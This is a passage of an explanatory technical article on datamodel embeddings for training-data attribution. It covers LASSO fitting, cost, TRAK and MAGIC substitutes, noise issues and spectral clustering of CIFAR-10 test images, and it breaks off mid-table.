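# Datamodel embeddings: grouping examples and comparing learning algorithms by their training-data dependencies

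## What a datamodel is and why its weights can serve as an embedding

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts what a machine-learning model would output on one particular example if trained on a different subset of the training data. It is a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea for image classifiers. Each datamodel in the paper has one weight per training example, which estimates how much including that training example raises or lowers the output. Because the weights describe which training data the model's prediction depends on, they can serve as an embedding, a vector that represents the predicted example and can be compared with the vectors of other examples. Researchers use these vectors to group examples, find features a model should not rely on, and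 compare two ways of training on the same data.

### Predicting the result of training on other data

If a classifier labels a photograph as an airplane, we could learn which training photographs that answer depends on by deleting some of them, retraining and checking the new answer. But a training set of d examples has 2^d subsets, which is too many to try. A datamodel replaces the retraining with a formula fitted to a sample of those subsets.

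The learning algorithm, written A, is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model: network architecture, optimizer, data augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes to the training images) and any pre-training. The target example x is the example whose output needs explaining, usually one from the test set. For any subset S′ of the training set S, the output function f_A(x; S′) gives the result of training with A on S′ and evaluating the finished model on x. The indicator vector 1_S′ records membership. It has d entries, with a 1 for every training example in S′ and a 0 for every other. A linear datamodel for x then has the form

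g(1_S′) = θ · 1_S′ + θ_0.

The dot product adds up the entries of θ that belong to examples in S′. Each entry θ_j is the attribution weight of training example j, and θ_0 is a constant. The formula depends only on which training images are present. To find θ, Ilyas and colleagues trained a large pool of networks on random subsets and regressed the outputs on the indicator vectors, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

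### The correct-class margin

Correctness, which is 1 if the model classifies x correctly and 0 if not, is the simplest output to predict but a poor target for regression. Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For over 30% of the test images, either all of their networks were right or all were wrong, so correctness never varied and a regression had nothing to fit. Correctness also ignores the model's confidence, and least-squares regression suits continuous quantities better than yes-or-no ones.

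They chose the correct-class margin instead, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A logit is the raw score that a classifier assigns to a class before it converts scores into probabilities. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. To check this choice, they trained 200 networks on one fixed random subset and tested whether the outputs for each image followed a normal distribution, the textbook condition for least squares. Correctness, the probability of the correct class, and the cross-entropy loss failed the test for almost every image, while margins showed no sign of departing from normality.

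Suppose, for example, that the training set has four images and the target is a photograph of a cat. Two training cats have weights 1.5 and 0.8, a truck has weight 0, a dog in the same pose has weight −1.0, and θ_0 is −0.2. The predicted margin after training on all four is 1.1. Removing the truck leaves this prediction unchanged, but removing the cat with weight 1.5 lowers it to −0.4, which means the model is predicted to misclassify the target.

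Margins also have a theoretical advantage, which Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) illustrate with a stylised example in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Suppose the probability of the correct label is an S-shaped function of the share of closely related training examples that are present. When most are present, the probability is near 1 and removing one example barely changes it, but removing many can reduce it to almost 0. The individual effects then add up to far less than the effect of removing the group, and for a sharp threshold the gap can grow exponentially with group size. Converting the probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line, so the individual effects add up exactly to the group effect. The correct-class margin is closely related to the log-odds, but it compares the correct class with the highest-scoring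 other class rather than with all the others together.

### How well linear datamodels predict

Ilyas and colleagues first tested the datamodels on random CIFAR-10 subsets that were not used to fit them. For each subset, they trained 100 networks, averaged the networks' margins on each test image, and compared these averages with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation exceeded 0.99.

That figure makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. It pools all the test images, so part of it comes from easy images having high margins whatever the training subset, although a plot of three randomly picked images still shows a clear line within each. It also uses outputs averaged over many networks, which removes training noise, and ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* points out that the linear fit looks worse without that averaging. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues,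 2023) later proposed a measure that avoids the pooling by computing the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs for each example, then averaging over examples. Datamodels did well on that measure too, and Park and colleagues treat them as an "oracle" that is accurate but often too computationally demanding to use.

Datamodels are fitted to random subsets of the training set, so predicting the effect of removing deliberately chosen images is a harder test than predicting results on new random subsets. A linear datamodel predicts the effect of removing a group R as θ · 1_R, the sum of the group's weights. To test these predictions, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, retrained repeatedly and measured the change in margin. Some groups contained the images with the highest or lowest datamodel weights, and others contained images that other attribution and similarity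 methods had ranked as most relevant. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.90 on FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a set of satellite images in 62 land-use classes. The FMoW networks had only 34% accuracy when trained on the full training set, against 93% for CIFAR-10, so datamodels can make accurate predictions even for weak classifiers.

The weights also identified the training images that mattered most to a prediction. For an estimated 20% of 300 sampled CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 40 of the training images with the highest weights would cause the model to misclassify the test image. The best competing method needed to remove more than 600 to flip the same share. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight barely changed the margin.

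### Why a sum of weights works, and when it fails

Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a plain sum should capture something as tangled as training a neural network. Saunshi and colleagues supplied part of one. Any function of a subset splits into a constant, a term for each single example, a term for each pair, each triple and so on. The best linear datamodel keeps the constant and the single-example terms, and its error is exactly the combined squared size of everything else. They also proved that each weight in this best fit equals the average change in output from including that example:

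θ_j = E[output with example j − output without it],

where the average runs over random choices of the other training data. The penalty in the actual regression shrinks these values and sets the smallest to zero.

The terms for pairs and triples can be large only if the output depends strongly on the exact make-up of the training set. Two large random subsets that share a core of examples should usually give similar behaviour on a test image, so these terms should usually be small. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the share of the output that a linear datamodel misses on 1,000 test images. It was below 0.1 for almost half of them and much larger for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. However, their measure counts the constant as part of the fit, so an image with a large, steady margin scores well even if the weights explain none of its variation.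 This accounts for part of the difference between confident and borderline images.

Fixed weights fail when the value of one piece of data depends on another. If two training images are near-copies, either may be enough, so the second helps only when the first is missing. If two facts are useful only in combination, neither has value alone. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses a task built with both kinds of dependence, in which 24 groups of training data supply the steps of short arithmetic chains. After 1,024 observed subsets, a linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on new subsets. The better of the paper's two datamodels with interactions had an error of 0.071.

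They designed that task to contain strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller on other tasks. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on associations between sports and music, the explained variance rose from 0.579 with a linear datamodel to 0.668 with a single interaction model. On news classification, the attribution errors were close. Their units were whole groups of data, whereas the CIFAR-10 work used single images among 50,000. The results are a reason to distrust linear weights when the training set consists of a few large, interdependent data sources, but they do not invalidate the 2022 figures.

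### From weights to an embedding

Ilyas and colleagues then proposed that the vector θ, which holds the parameters of a predictor, can also be read as a description of the target example x. The datamodel embedding of x is this weight vector, which has one coordinate per training example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Stacking the embeddings of many target examples as rows gives an attribution matrix.

If the same training images raise the margin on two test images by similar amounts, the two vectors lie close together. If the two predictions depend on no training images in common, at least one of the vectors is zero at every coordinate, so θ_a · θ_b = 0 and the vectors are orthogonal. Two airplane photographs, one taken against the sky and one on a runway, share a label but may depend on different training photographs, in which case their embeddings would be far apart.

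The signs of the weights also matter. A training image of a cat that raises the margin on a test cat can lower it on a similar-looking dog, because the correct class is different. Two examples that depend on the same data in opposite ways therefore get vectors that point away from each other. Individual CIFAR-10 embeddings fit this pattern, with the largest positive weights tending to fall on similar-looking training images of the same class and the most negative weights on similar-looking images from other classes.

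Each coordinate of a datamodel embedding has a fixed meaning, since coordinate j always refers to training example j. In the more familiar kind of embedding, the activations in a network's next-to-last layer, coordinates have no set meaning from one network to the next, and in 2022 researchers still disagreed about how to match them even between networks of the same architecture. Datamodel embeddings need no matching as long as the training set stays the same, so one can subtract or average them across target examples and across learning algorithms. The ModelDiff method of comparing two algorithms relies on this. The values are still specific to the algorithm that produced them. Weights fitted for a small network, ResNet-9, also predicted the effects of removing training examples in the larger ResNet-18, but less accurately.

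Datamodel embeddings also vary in many more directions than next-to-last-layer embeddings do. For the CIFAR-10 training images, ten directions captured 90% of the variation in the next-to-last-layer embeddings, while the top 500 directions captured only half of the variation in the datamodel embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer representation. But noise in the estimated weights would also spread variation over many directions, so the count is weak evidence of richness until someone checks the directions by retraining.

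### Averages over training runs

A datamodel describes the whole distribution of models that a learning algorithm yields, and so does its embedding. Train twice on the same data from different random starting weights, and the two networks will disagree on some test images. Nothing in the training data accounts for the disagreement. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this precise. For a fixed training subset, let f be the output of a random training run and f̂ the prediction. Then

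E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A better attribution method can shrink the first term to zero, but the second is the variance of training itself, which no choice of datamodel weights can reduce. A datamodel embedding can therefore support the claim that networks trained this way tend to rely on certain images when they classify x, but it cannot establish why one particular network got x wrong. To answer that question, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the network's starting weights and the order of the data, and predict how that specific run would have changed if the training data had been different.

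*f-INE* (2025) warns that data with low influence in one training run may matter in the next, so deleting it based on scores from a single run can cause an unexpected drop in performance. Averaging over runs can also hide an example's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that the training set should be treated as determining a distribution over models. Removing an example could widen that distribution without moving its mean, and a datamodel fitted by least squares would miss this change.

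### Subpopulations, spurious features and influence functions

A subpopulation is a group of examples that share a feature the model uses, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Airplanes against a blue sky could be one. If the model's predictions on these examples depend on the same training data, their embeddings should lie near each other or extend in a common direction, and a researcher can then find the group without knowing what to look for.

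A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, photographs of spiders often show a web. A classifier can do well on them by answering "spider" whenever a web is present, but it will then mislabel a moth caught in a web. The moth photograph's embedding should have negative weights on training photographs of spiders in webs, because training on those images makes the classifier less likely to answer "moth".

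Influence functions are an older tool from robust statistics that estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The idea is to increase the weight of one training example z in the training loss by a tiny amount ε and to work out, by calculus, how fast the loss L on the target example x changes. The answer is

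−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where the two gradients show how each example's loss responds to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With n training examples, deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so multiplying the formula by −1/n gives the predicted effect of the deletion. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model that sits at its minimum. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched actual retraining. Deep networks break the assumptions, and there Park and colleagues found that influence estimates predicted the results of retraining far less well than datamodels did. Their attraction is the price: they need one trained model, or a few, where accurate datamodels can take tens or even hundreds of thousands.

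## Estimating the embeddings: choices, cost and cheaper substitutes

All target examples can share one pool of trained networks, so the expensive part of estimating datamodel embeddings happens only once.

### Fitting one datamodel per target

Ilyas and colleagues followed four steps:

1. Choose the subsampling fraction α and draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, each holding that share of the training set.
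2. Train one network from scratch on each subset.
3. Run every network on all the target examples and record the correct-class margins.
4. For each target example, fit the weights that best predict its m margins from the m indicator vectors.

The networks are not needed after the third step, because the regressions use only a record of which images each network trained on and the margins it produced.

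The fourth step is a LASSO regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For a target example x, it finds the w that minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ (w · 1_Sᵢ − f_A(x; Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (The regression also fits the constant θ_0, which the formula omits.) The penalty reflects an expectation that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training set. It keeps a weight at exactly zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty. Without it, the weights overfit badly: 300,000 networks with λ = 0 gave a larger error than 10,000 networks with the best λ.

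Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each target. They set aside 50,000 networks, fitted the weights on the rest at 100 values of λ spread over a hundredfold range, and kept the value whose weights best predicted the margins of the held-out networks. They then refitted the weights using all the networks.

Training images can also be targets, but the regression for each one leaves out every subset that contains it. A network trained on an image will usually classify it correctly whatever else was in the subset, which would hide the influence of the other images. This exclusion removes half of the networks at α = 50% and three quarters at α = 75%.

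### What it cost in 2022

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks at α = 50%. Each took about 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so training them all took roughly 59 GPU-days, or a little over a week on eight GPUs. They also trained 1.5 million networks at α = 10%, 750,000 at 20% and 600,000 at 75%.

An attribution weight compares networks that trained on an image with networks that did not, so its precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. That group has about 150,000 networks in each of the four pools. Reaching that number takes the fewest networks in total when the split is even, at α = 50%.

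At α = 50%, the indicator vectors for the regressions took up about 60 GB, and standard LASSO software either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. Ilyas and colleagues therefore wrote a GPU solver that fits the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass. They also released the fitted datamodels and the predictions of four million networks, so anyone for whom their datasets and architectures are enough can skip the training.

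The 17-second figure is for a small network and 32-by-32-pixel images. The total compute grows in proportion to the compute needed for a single training run, so the method quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

### How α sets the granularity

The subsampling fraction α also changes what the weights measure. If the target is a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky and α is close to 1, almost every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, and the networks classify the target correctly every time. No single training image seems to matter, so all of them get weights near zero, even though removing the whole group would make the predictions noticeably worse. With a smaller α, some subsets contain few or none of these photographs, so the margin varies and the regression can divide the group's effect among its members.

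A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the output is 1 if a subset contains at least one of k interchangeable images, and 0 otherwise. Adding one of these images changes the output only if the other k − 1 are all missing, so its average effect is about

θ_j = (1 − α)^(k−1).

For a group of ten images, each image's weight is 0.002 at α = 50%, which the penalty would probably set to zero. At α = 10% the weight is 0.39, which makes the group easy to see. But the ten weights then add up to 3.9, while removing all ten images from the full training set would lower the output by only 1. Weights fitted at a low α are therefore good for finding large groups but can be poor at predicting the effect of removing those groups from the full set. They also describe weaker models, since the CIFAR-10 networks had 72% accuracy when trained on a tenth of the data and 90% when trained on half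 of it.

A low α works poorly for an unusual image that the networks classify correctly only because of a few training images. Those few images are nearly always missing, along with most of the training set, and the regression spreads the variation in the margin over many absent images. A high α isolates the few that matter, because the networks classify the target correctly unless one of them is missing.

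Ilyas and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation. They generated 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, each present in between 10% and 50% of the points, and used a linear regression in place of the neural network. They then compared the true effect of removing all points with a given feature with the datamodels' predictions. Datamodels with a high α predicted best for rare features, and those with a low α for common ones. The pattern was less clear for real images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the largest weights in the datamodel at α = 10% were on a set of near-duplicates that did not stand out in the datamodel at 50%, while for other images the reverse happened. No single α is correct, and the clusters of embeddings also change with α.

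### The simpler difference-of-means estimate

There is an estimate that needs no regression at all. To study memorisation, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had in 2020 also trained networks on random subsets, and estimated the influence of training image j on target x as

P(x is classified correctly | j is in the subset) − P(x is classified correctly | j is not in the subset).

The weights of the best linear datamodel measure this same average effect, but on the margin instead of correctness. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the weights match the average effect on the margin for α = 50% and an unlimited number of networks, apart from a factor very close to 1 for a large training set. But with a limited number of networks, the details of the fit matter a lot. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs on CIFAR-10 as they changed one choice at a time.

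| Method | Networks | Output | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

The first row has half as many networks as there are weights to estimate. Training four times as many networks nearly doubled the correlation, but switching from correctness to margins quadrupled it without training any more networks. The LASSO penalty then raised it by another half. The penalty helps because each prediction sums about 25,000 weights, so small errors in weights that should be zero accumulate. These errors would also distort the distances between embeddings.

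### How many networks are enough?

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), who introduced the ModelDiff method in *MODELDIFF*, checked how much embeddings change with the number of networks used to estimate them. They estimated embeddings from 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The embeddings from 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those from 50,000, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are orthogonal. The ten main directions of variation in the 5,000-network embeddings also explained about as much of the variation in the 50,000-network embeddings as they did in the 5,000-network ones, and vice versa.

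This is encouraging, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so even the smallest pool had about one network per weight. The same ratio for CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 networks, which is the number Shah and colleagues used for each learning algorithm they compared on that dataset. For Living17, which has 88,400 training images of animals in 17 classes, they used 120,000. Both ratios are near the lower end of the range tested on Waterbirds, and that test provides no evidence that fewer than one network per weight would be enough.

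### TRAK, a substitute based on gradients

TRAK replaces most of the retraining with gradients of a network's output with respect to its parameters. Park and colleagues first approximate the trained network as a linear function of its parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients, and a long-established formula gives the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.

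The gradient has one entry for every parameter, often millions, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector of length k. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. If φ(x) is the short vector for the target and the rows of Φ are the short vectors for the training examples, one network gives the attribution weights

τ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

Q is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 minus the probability the network assigns to each training example's correct label. A training example gets a large weight if its gradient resembles the target's and the network assigns its correct label a low probability. The inverse matrix in the middle reduces the weight of directions common across the training set. TRAK averages these results over several networks, each trained on a random subset. On datasets with many classes, it also shrinks the weights and sets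 the smallest to zero.

The formula also limits TRAK embeddings computed from a single network. Every row of the attribution matrix is a combination of the same k vectors, and two targets with the same φ(x) get the same embedding. One can therefore use short gradient vectors directly, as influence embeddings do.

Park and colleagues compare such substitutes using the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs, averaged over targets. This is the measure described earlier, which they call the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The predicted output for a random subset is the sum of its members' attribution weights, and the true output comes from training networks on that subset. If training had no randomness, a perfect method would score 1. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training set, and averaged the outputs of five networks per subset. The evaluation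 therefore required 500 networks, several times more than TRAK itself needs.

By this score, TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks and 0.329 with 100 snapshots from only five training runs, so most of the remaining training computation is avoidable too.

Embeddings can differ from datamodel embeddings despite a good LDS, because the LDS tests sums over thousands of training examples. An embedding is useful only if its individual coordinates, or at least the large ones, are right. When Park and colleagues compared TRAK weights with datamodel weights, the average rank correlation was only 0.26 across training examples with nonzero datamodel weights. Influence functions reached 0.03, and noise in both sets of weights lowers TRAK's figure, but TRAK and datamodel embeddings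 are clearly not interchangeable coordinate by coordinate.

TRAK weights may still lead to the same conclusions. Park and colleagues reran one of the ModelDiff comparisons with them and found similar distinguishing features using a hundredth of the computation. This was a single case study of features that strongly affect many images, and such features are the easiest to recover from noisy weights. TRAK also requires a differentiable model, whereas the original regression works for any learning algorithm, including decision trees.

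### Using smaller models as proxies

Computing attributions for a small model and using them for a large one also saves computation. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with image classifiers of different widths. They computed TRAK weights for each width and measured how well these predicted the largest model's outputs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the LDS was 0.21 at best and fell only to 0.19 for models up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the small model was more than 1,000 times smaller.

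Khaddaj and colleagues caution that all of these scores are low, which they attribute to the limits of current attribution methods and to randomness in training. They warn that more accurate methods could show a different trade-off. If TRAK captures only the coarsest dependencies on the training data, a small model may share those with a large one but differ in everything TRAK misses.

Their experiments on language models show where proxies can fail. They trained models of several sizes on ten training distributions and compared the losses. The losses of 57-million-parameter models, trained with 175 times less compute, closely tracked those of 760-million-parameter models across the ten distributions. But embeddings describe individual examples, and agreement on individual examples varied. It was strong for most examples in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and weaker for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension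 test.

Proxies are also unsuitable for some comparisons of learning algorithms. The architecture is part of the algorithm, so replacing two large models with small ones yields a comparison of the small ones. If the aim is to find out what a larger network learns differently from a smaller one, using a small proxy for the larger network removes the size difference being studied.

### More accurate estimates since 2025

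The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom, like influence functions, computes the effect of slightly changing each training example's weight in the training loss, but it differentiates through the entire training run. The result is a metagradient, a vector with one entry per training example, which can be used as an embedding, as θ can.

Computing a metagradient by saving the model after every update and working backwards takes far too much storage for a long run. The REPLAY algorithm reduces memory use to a practical level. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that REPLAY computes a metagradient with an amount of compute comparable to training, and that MAGIC predicts the effects of removing training data almost perfectly. MAGIC's predictions are far better than TRAK's, so the low scores of earlier methods did not reflect a limit on what attribution can achieve,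 at least for a single training run with fixed randomness.

One drawback of using MAGIC for embeddings is that each metagradient covers only one target. Each takes roughly as much compute as one training run, so embedding the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take the equivalent of about 10,000 runs. That is far fewer than the 300,000 runs used in 2022, although those also covered all 50,000 training images. TRAK needs only about 100 runs. MAGIC is a better fit when there is only one output to explain. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses it in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from recorded demonstrations, to estimate how each demonstration affects a single performance measure.

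The method also needs "metasmooth" training, in which metagradients predict the effect of small changes to the data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters, had to modify learning algorithms to give them this property. If an algorithm is modified this way, the embeddings describe the modified version. They also describe only one training run, so characterising the algorithm would require averaging over several runs.

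MAGIC measures the effect of small changes around the full training set, which resembles fitting datamodels with α close to 1. It should therefore have the same problem with the plane on a blue sky, because when hundreds of similar photographs support the prediction, slightly reducing the weight of one hardly changes it. Predicting small removals more accurately does not necessarily produce better embeddings for finding large groups.

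Other work avoids gradients. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model, AirRep, to produce text representations suited to attribution. For the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, AirRep had a higher LDS on four datasets than LoGra, a leading gradient-based method. The paper also applied the same AirRep model, trained only on data from the 0.5B model, to Qwen2.5 versions with up to 7 billion parameters.

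### Errors shared between targets

Reusing one pool of networks for all targets saves a lot of computation, but it complicates the search for patterns in the embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network that happens to have an unusually high margin on one picture of a dog is likely to have a high margin on other dogs too. The regressions for all the dogs then share some noise.

The effect is easiest to work out for least squares without a penalty. Let X be the table of indicator vectors, with one row per network, and let e_a be the noise in the margins for target a. The error in the estimated embedding of a is

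(XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ e_a.

The formula for another target b differs only in e_b. If the noise for a and b has correlation ρ across networks, the errors in their embeddings also have correlation ρ at every coordinate. Training more networks makes the errors smaller but does not make them independent. The LASSO penalty complicates the formula but does not remove the shared noise.

Suppose that two dog pictures depend on entirely different training images, so their true embeddings are orthogonal. If noise makes up a fifth of the squared length of each estimated embedding and the noise correlation ρ is 0.5, the estimates will have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Two random vectors with 50,000 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.004 in magnitude, so a clustering method could easily treat the two pictures as related. This error is hard to notice because shared noise tends to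 link images that look alike, which makes the false pattern look reasonable.

TRAK has a similar problem, because all targets share its networks and random matrices. The problem can also affect comparisons of two learning algorithms. Each algorithm has its own pool of networks, so noise shared by many targets in the first pool will be missing from the second and can be mistaken for a feature that only the first algorithm uses.

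To guard against similarities caused by shared training noise, one can split the pool of training runs in half, fit embeddings separately on each half, and compare target a from the first half with target b from the second. The halves share no runs, so a similarity that persists is unlikely to come from that noise, but the embeddings from each half are noisier. Retraining without the training images that supposedly drive a group is a stronger test, because it uses new networks and directly checks whether those images drive the group.

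### When to normalise

Embeddings can differ in length as well as direction. Dividing each embedding by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) leaves only the direction. Ilyas and colleagues did this before looking for the main directions of variation, and Shah and colleagues did it before comparing two algorithms.

Normalising the embeddings makes sense when studying which training examples a prediction depends on, regardless of how strongly. Without it, a few targets with very long embeddings can dominate the analysis. Normalising is especially important when comparing algorithms, because their margins have no common scale. If one algorithm produces logits twice as large as another's, its datamodel weights are also twice as large, even if the two make identical predictions. The penalty also affects embedding length, since a larger λ shrinks the weights more and every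 target has its own λ.

Normalising discards the size of the effect. If one target has weights of 2 and 1 on two training images, and another has weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on the same two, their normalised embeddings are identical. Yet removing both images would lower the first target's margin by 3 and the second's by only 0.03. Predicting the effect of removing data therefore requires the original weights.

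Short embeddings may consist mostly of noise. Normalising stretches them to the same length as the rest, and if their errors are correlated, they can form a convincing cluster unrelated to the training data. It helps to check the original lengths of the embeddings in any group before interpreting it.

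## Clustering examples by the training data that drives them

Clustering the datamodel embeddings is one way to look for subpopulations. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with spectral clustering, a general-purpose method that connects similar items in a graph and looks for groups that are strongly connected internally but only weakly connected to each other.

### Spectral clustering step by step

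The inputs are one embedding θ per target and the number of clusters, k.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of targets a and b with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, w_ab = exp(−‖θ_a − θ_b‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls.
2. Treat the targets as the nodes of a graph, with w_ab as the weight of the edge between a and b.
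3. Add up the weights of each node's edges to get its degree, and form the Laplacian matrix L = D − W. W is the table of edge weights, and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per target, so a target's entries in the k eigenvectors serve as its k new coordinates.
5. Run k-means on the new coordinates. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

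The fourth step works because of an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, uses throughout. For any vector f with one number per target,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ab (f_a − f_b)²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. This is small only if strongly linked targets have nearly equal numbers. Among vectors of a fixed length, the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues make it as small as possible. The first gives every target the same number, has eigenvalue 0, and carries no information in a connected graph. The next ones have to vary somewhere, and they do so mostly across weak edges, which lie between groups. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, the eigenvalue 0 occurs k times, and all the targets in a piece get identical coordinates.

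### A worked example

In a small example with four training images, four targets have the embeddings a = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), c = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) and d = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). So a and b depend on the first two training images, and c and d depend on the last two.

The squared distance between a and b is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With σ = 0.5, their similarity is exp(−0.08/0.5) = 0.852, and c and d have the same similarity. Embeddings from different pairs are orthogonal and have length 1, so their squared distance is 2 and their similarity is exp(−4) = 0.018. Self-similarity can be left out, because it would add the same amount to D and W and cancel. Every target then has degree 0.852 + 2 × 0.018 = 0.889, and the Laplacian is:

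| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.889 | −0.852 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| b | −0.852 | 0.889 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| c | −0.018 | −0.018 | 0.889 | −0.852 |
| d | −0.018 | −0.018 | −0.852 | 0.889 |

Each row sums to 0, up to rounding, so (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The second eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), because multiplying the matrix by it gives 0.073 times the same vector. The first entry of the product, for example, is 0.889 − 0.852 + 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.073. The other two eigenvectors, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), separate targets within a pair, and both have eigenvalue 0.889 + 0.852 = 1.74.

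For k = 2, the new coordinates are (1, 1) for a and b, and (1, −1) for c and d. There are now only two distinct points, so k-means puts a and b in one cluster and c and d in the other.

A random walk on the graph that chooses each step with probability proportional to the edge weight leaves its pair on only about 4% of steps. Von Luxburg shows that when the Laplacian is divided by the degrees, spectral clustering looks for groups that such a walk seldom leaves. Finding the best groups exactly is too hard for large graphs, and the eigenvectors give an approximation with no guarantee of quality. On certain ladder-shaped graphs, spectral clustering without dividing by the degrees cuts a number of edges that grows with the length of the ladder, although cutting two would be enough.

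### Groups that k-means on the raw vectors would miss

k-means would also have found the two pairs in this example. It has trouble with groups that are long and thin, because it represents each one by a single centre and carves up the space into convex regions.

Suppose 12 airplane photographs form a chain. Each depends equally on two training images and shares one of them with the next photograph, so the first and last have none in common. Two more photographs share a training image with each other but none with the chain. k-means minimises the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centres. With normalised embeddings, this total is 10.58 for the correct grouping, which puts the chain in one cluster and the pair in the other. Cutting the chain after the seventh photograph and grouping the remaining five with the pair lowers the total to 10.43, so the k-means objective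 favours an incorrect grouping. Spectral clustering recovers the correct one if its graph links only photographs that share a training image, because the chain and the pair are then separate connected components.

This ability has a drawback for finding subpopulations. The two ends of the chain depend on entirely different training images, so the 12 photographs may have no feature in common. A low average cosine similarity within a cluster suggests that the algorithm has followed a chain.

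### The 2022 experiment on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues clustered the CIFAR-10 test images separately for each class, using embeddings estimated at α = 20%. They ran *SpectralClustering* from the Python library scikit-learn with an RBF kernel and k = 100, which divided the 1,000 test images in each class into 100 clusters averaging ten images each. The routine uses a Laplacian normalised by node degree and, by default, as many eigenvectors as clusters.

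They then ranked the clusters by their members' average distance to the cluster centre and displayed six random images from each of the tightest clusters. They concluded that each displayed cluster "seems to correspond to a specific subpopulation with shared, distinctive visual features", but they did not name the features or count how many clusters fitted that description.

For horses, they also displayed the top clusters at α = 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, but didn't comment on how the clusters changed. A cluster of test horses that all depend on the same ten training horses should fade as α rises, while one that depends on two near-copies should survive. In the simplified case of interchangeable training images, the weight of each member of a group of ten falls to 0.13 at α = 20% and practically 0 at 75%, while each member of a pair still has a weight of 0.25 at 75%. The displays are poor evidence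 on this point, though, because the top-ranked clusters differ at each α, and a cluster can drop out by becoming slightly looser than others.

### Kernel width

The kernel width is hard to choose for embeddings with tens of thousands of coordinates, most of them zero. Two such vectors usually have few large weights in common, so most pairs are nearly orthogonal. After normalisation, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so it is close to 2 for almost every pair. The useful information is in the small differences from that value.

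Suppose each of the 1,000 images in a class has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with nine related images and is orthogonal to the other 990. The table shows the result of applying the kernel to these images.

| σ | Weight of a related pair relative to an unrelated one | Share of an image's degree due to its nine relatives |
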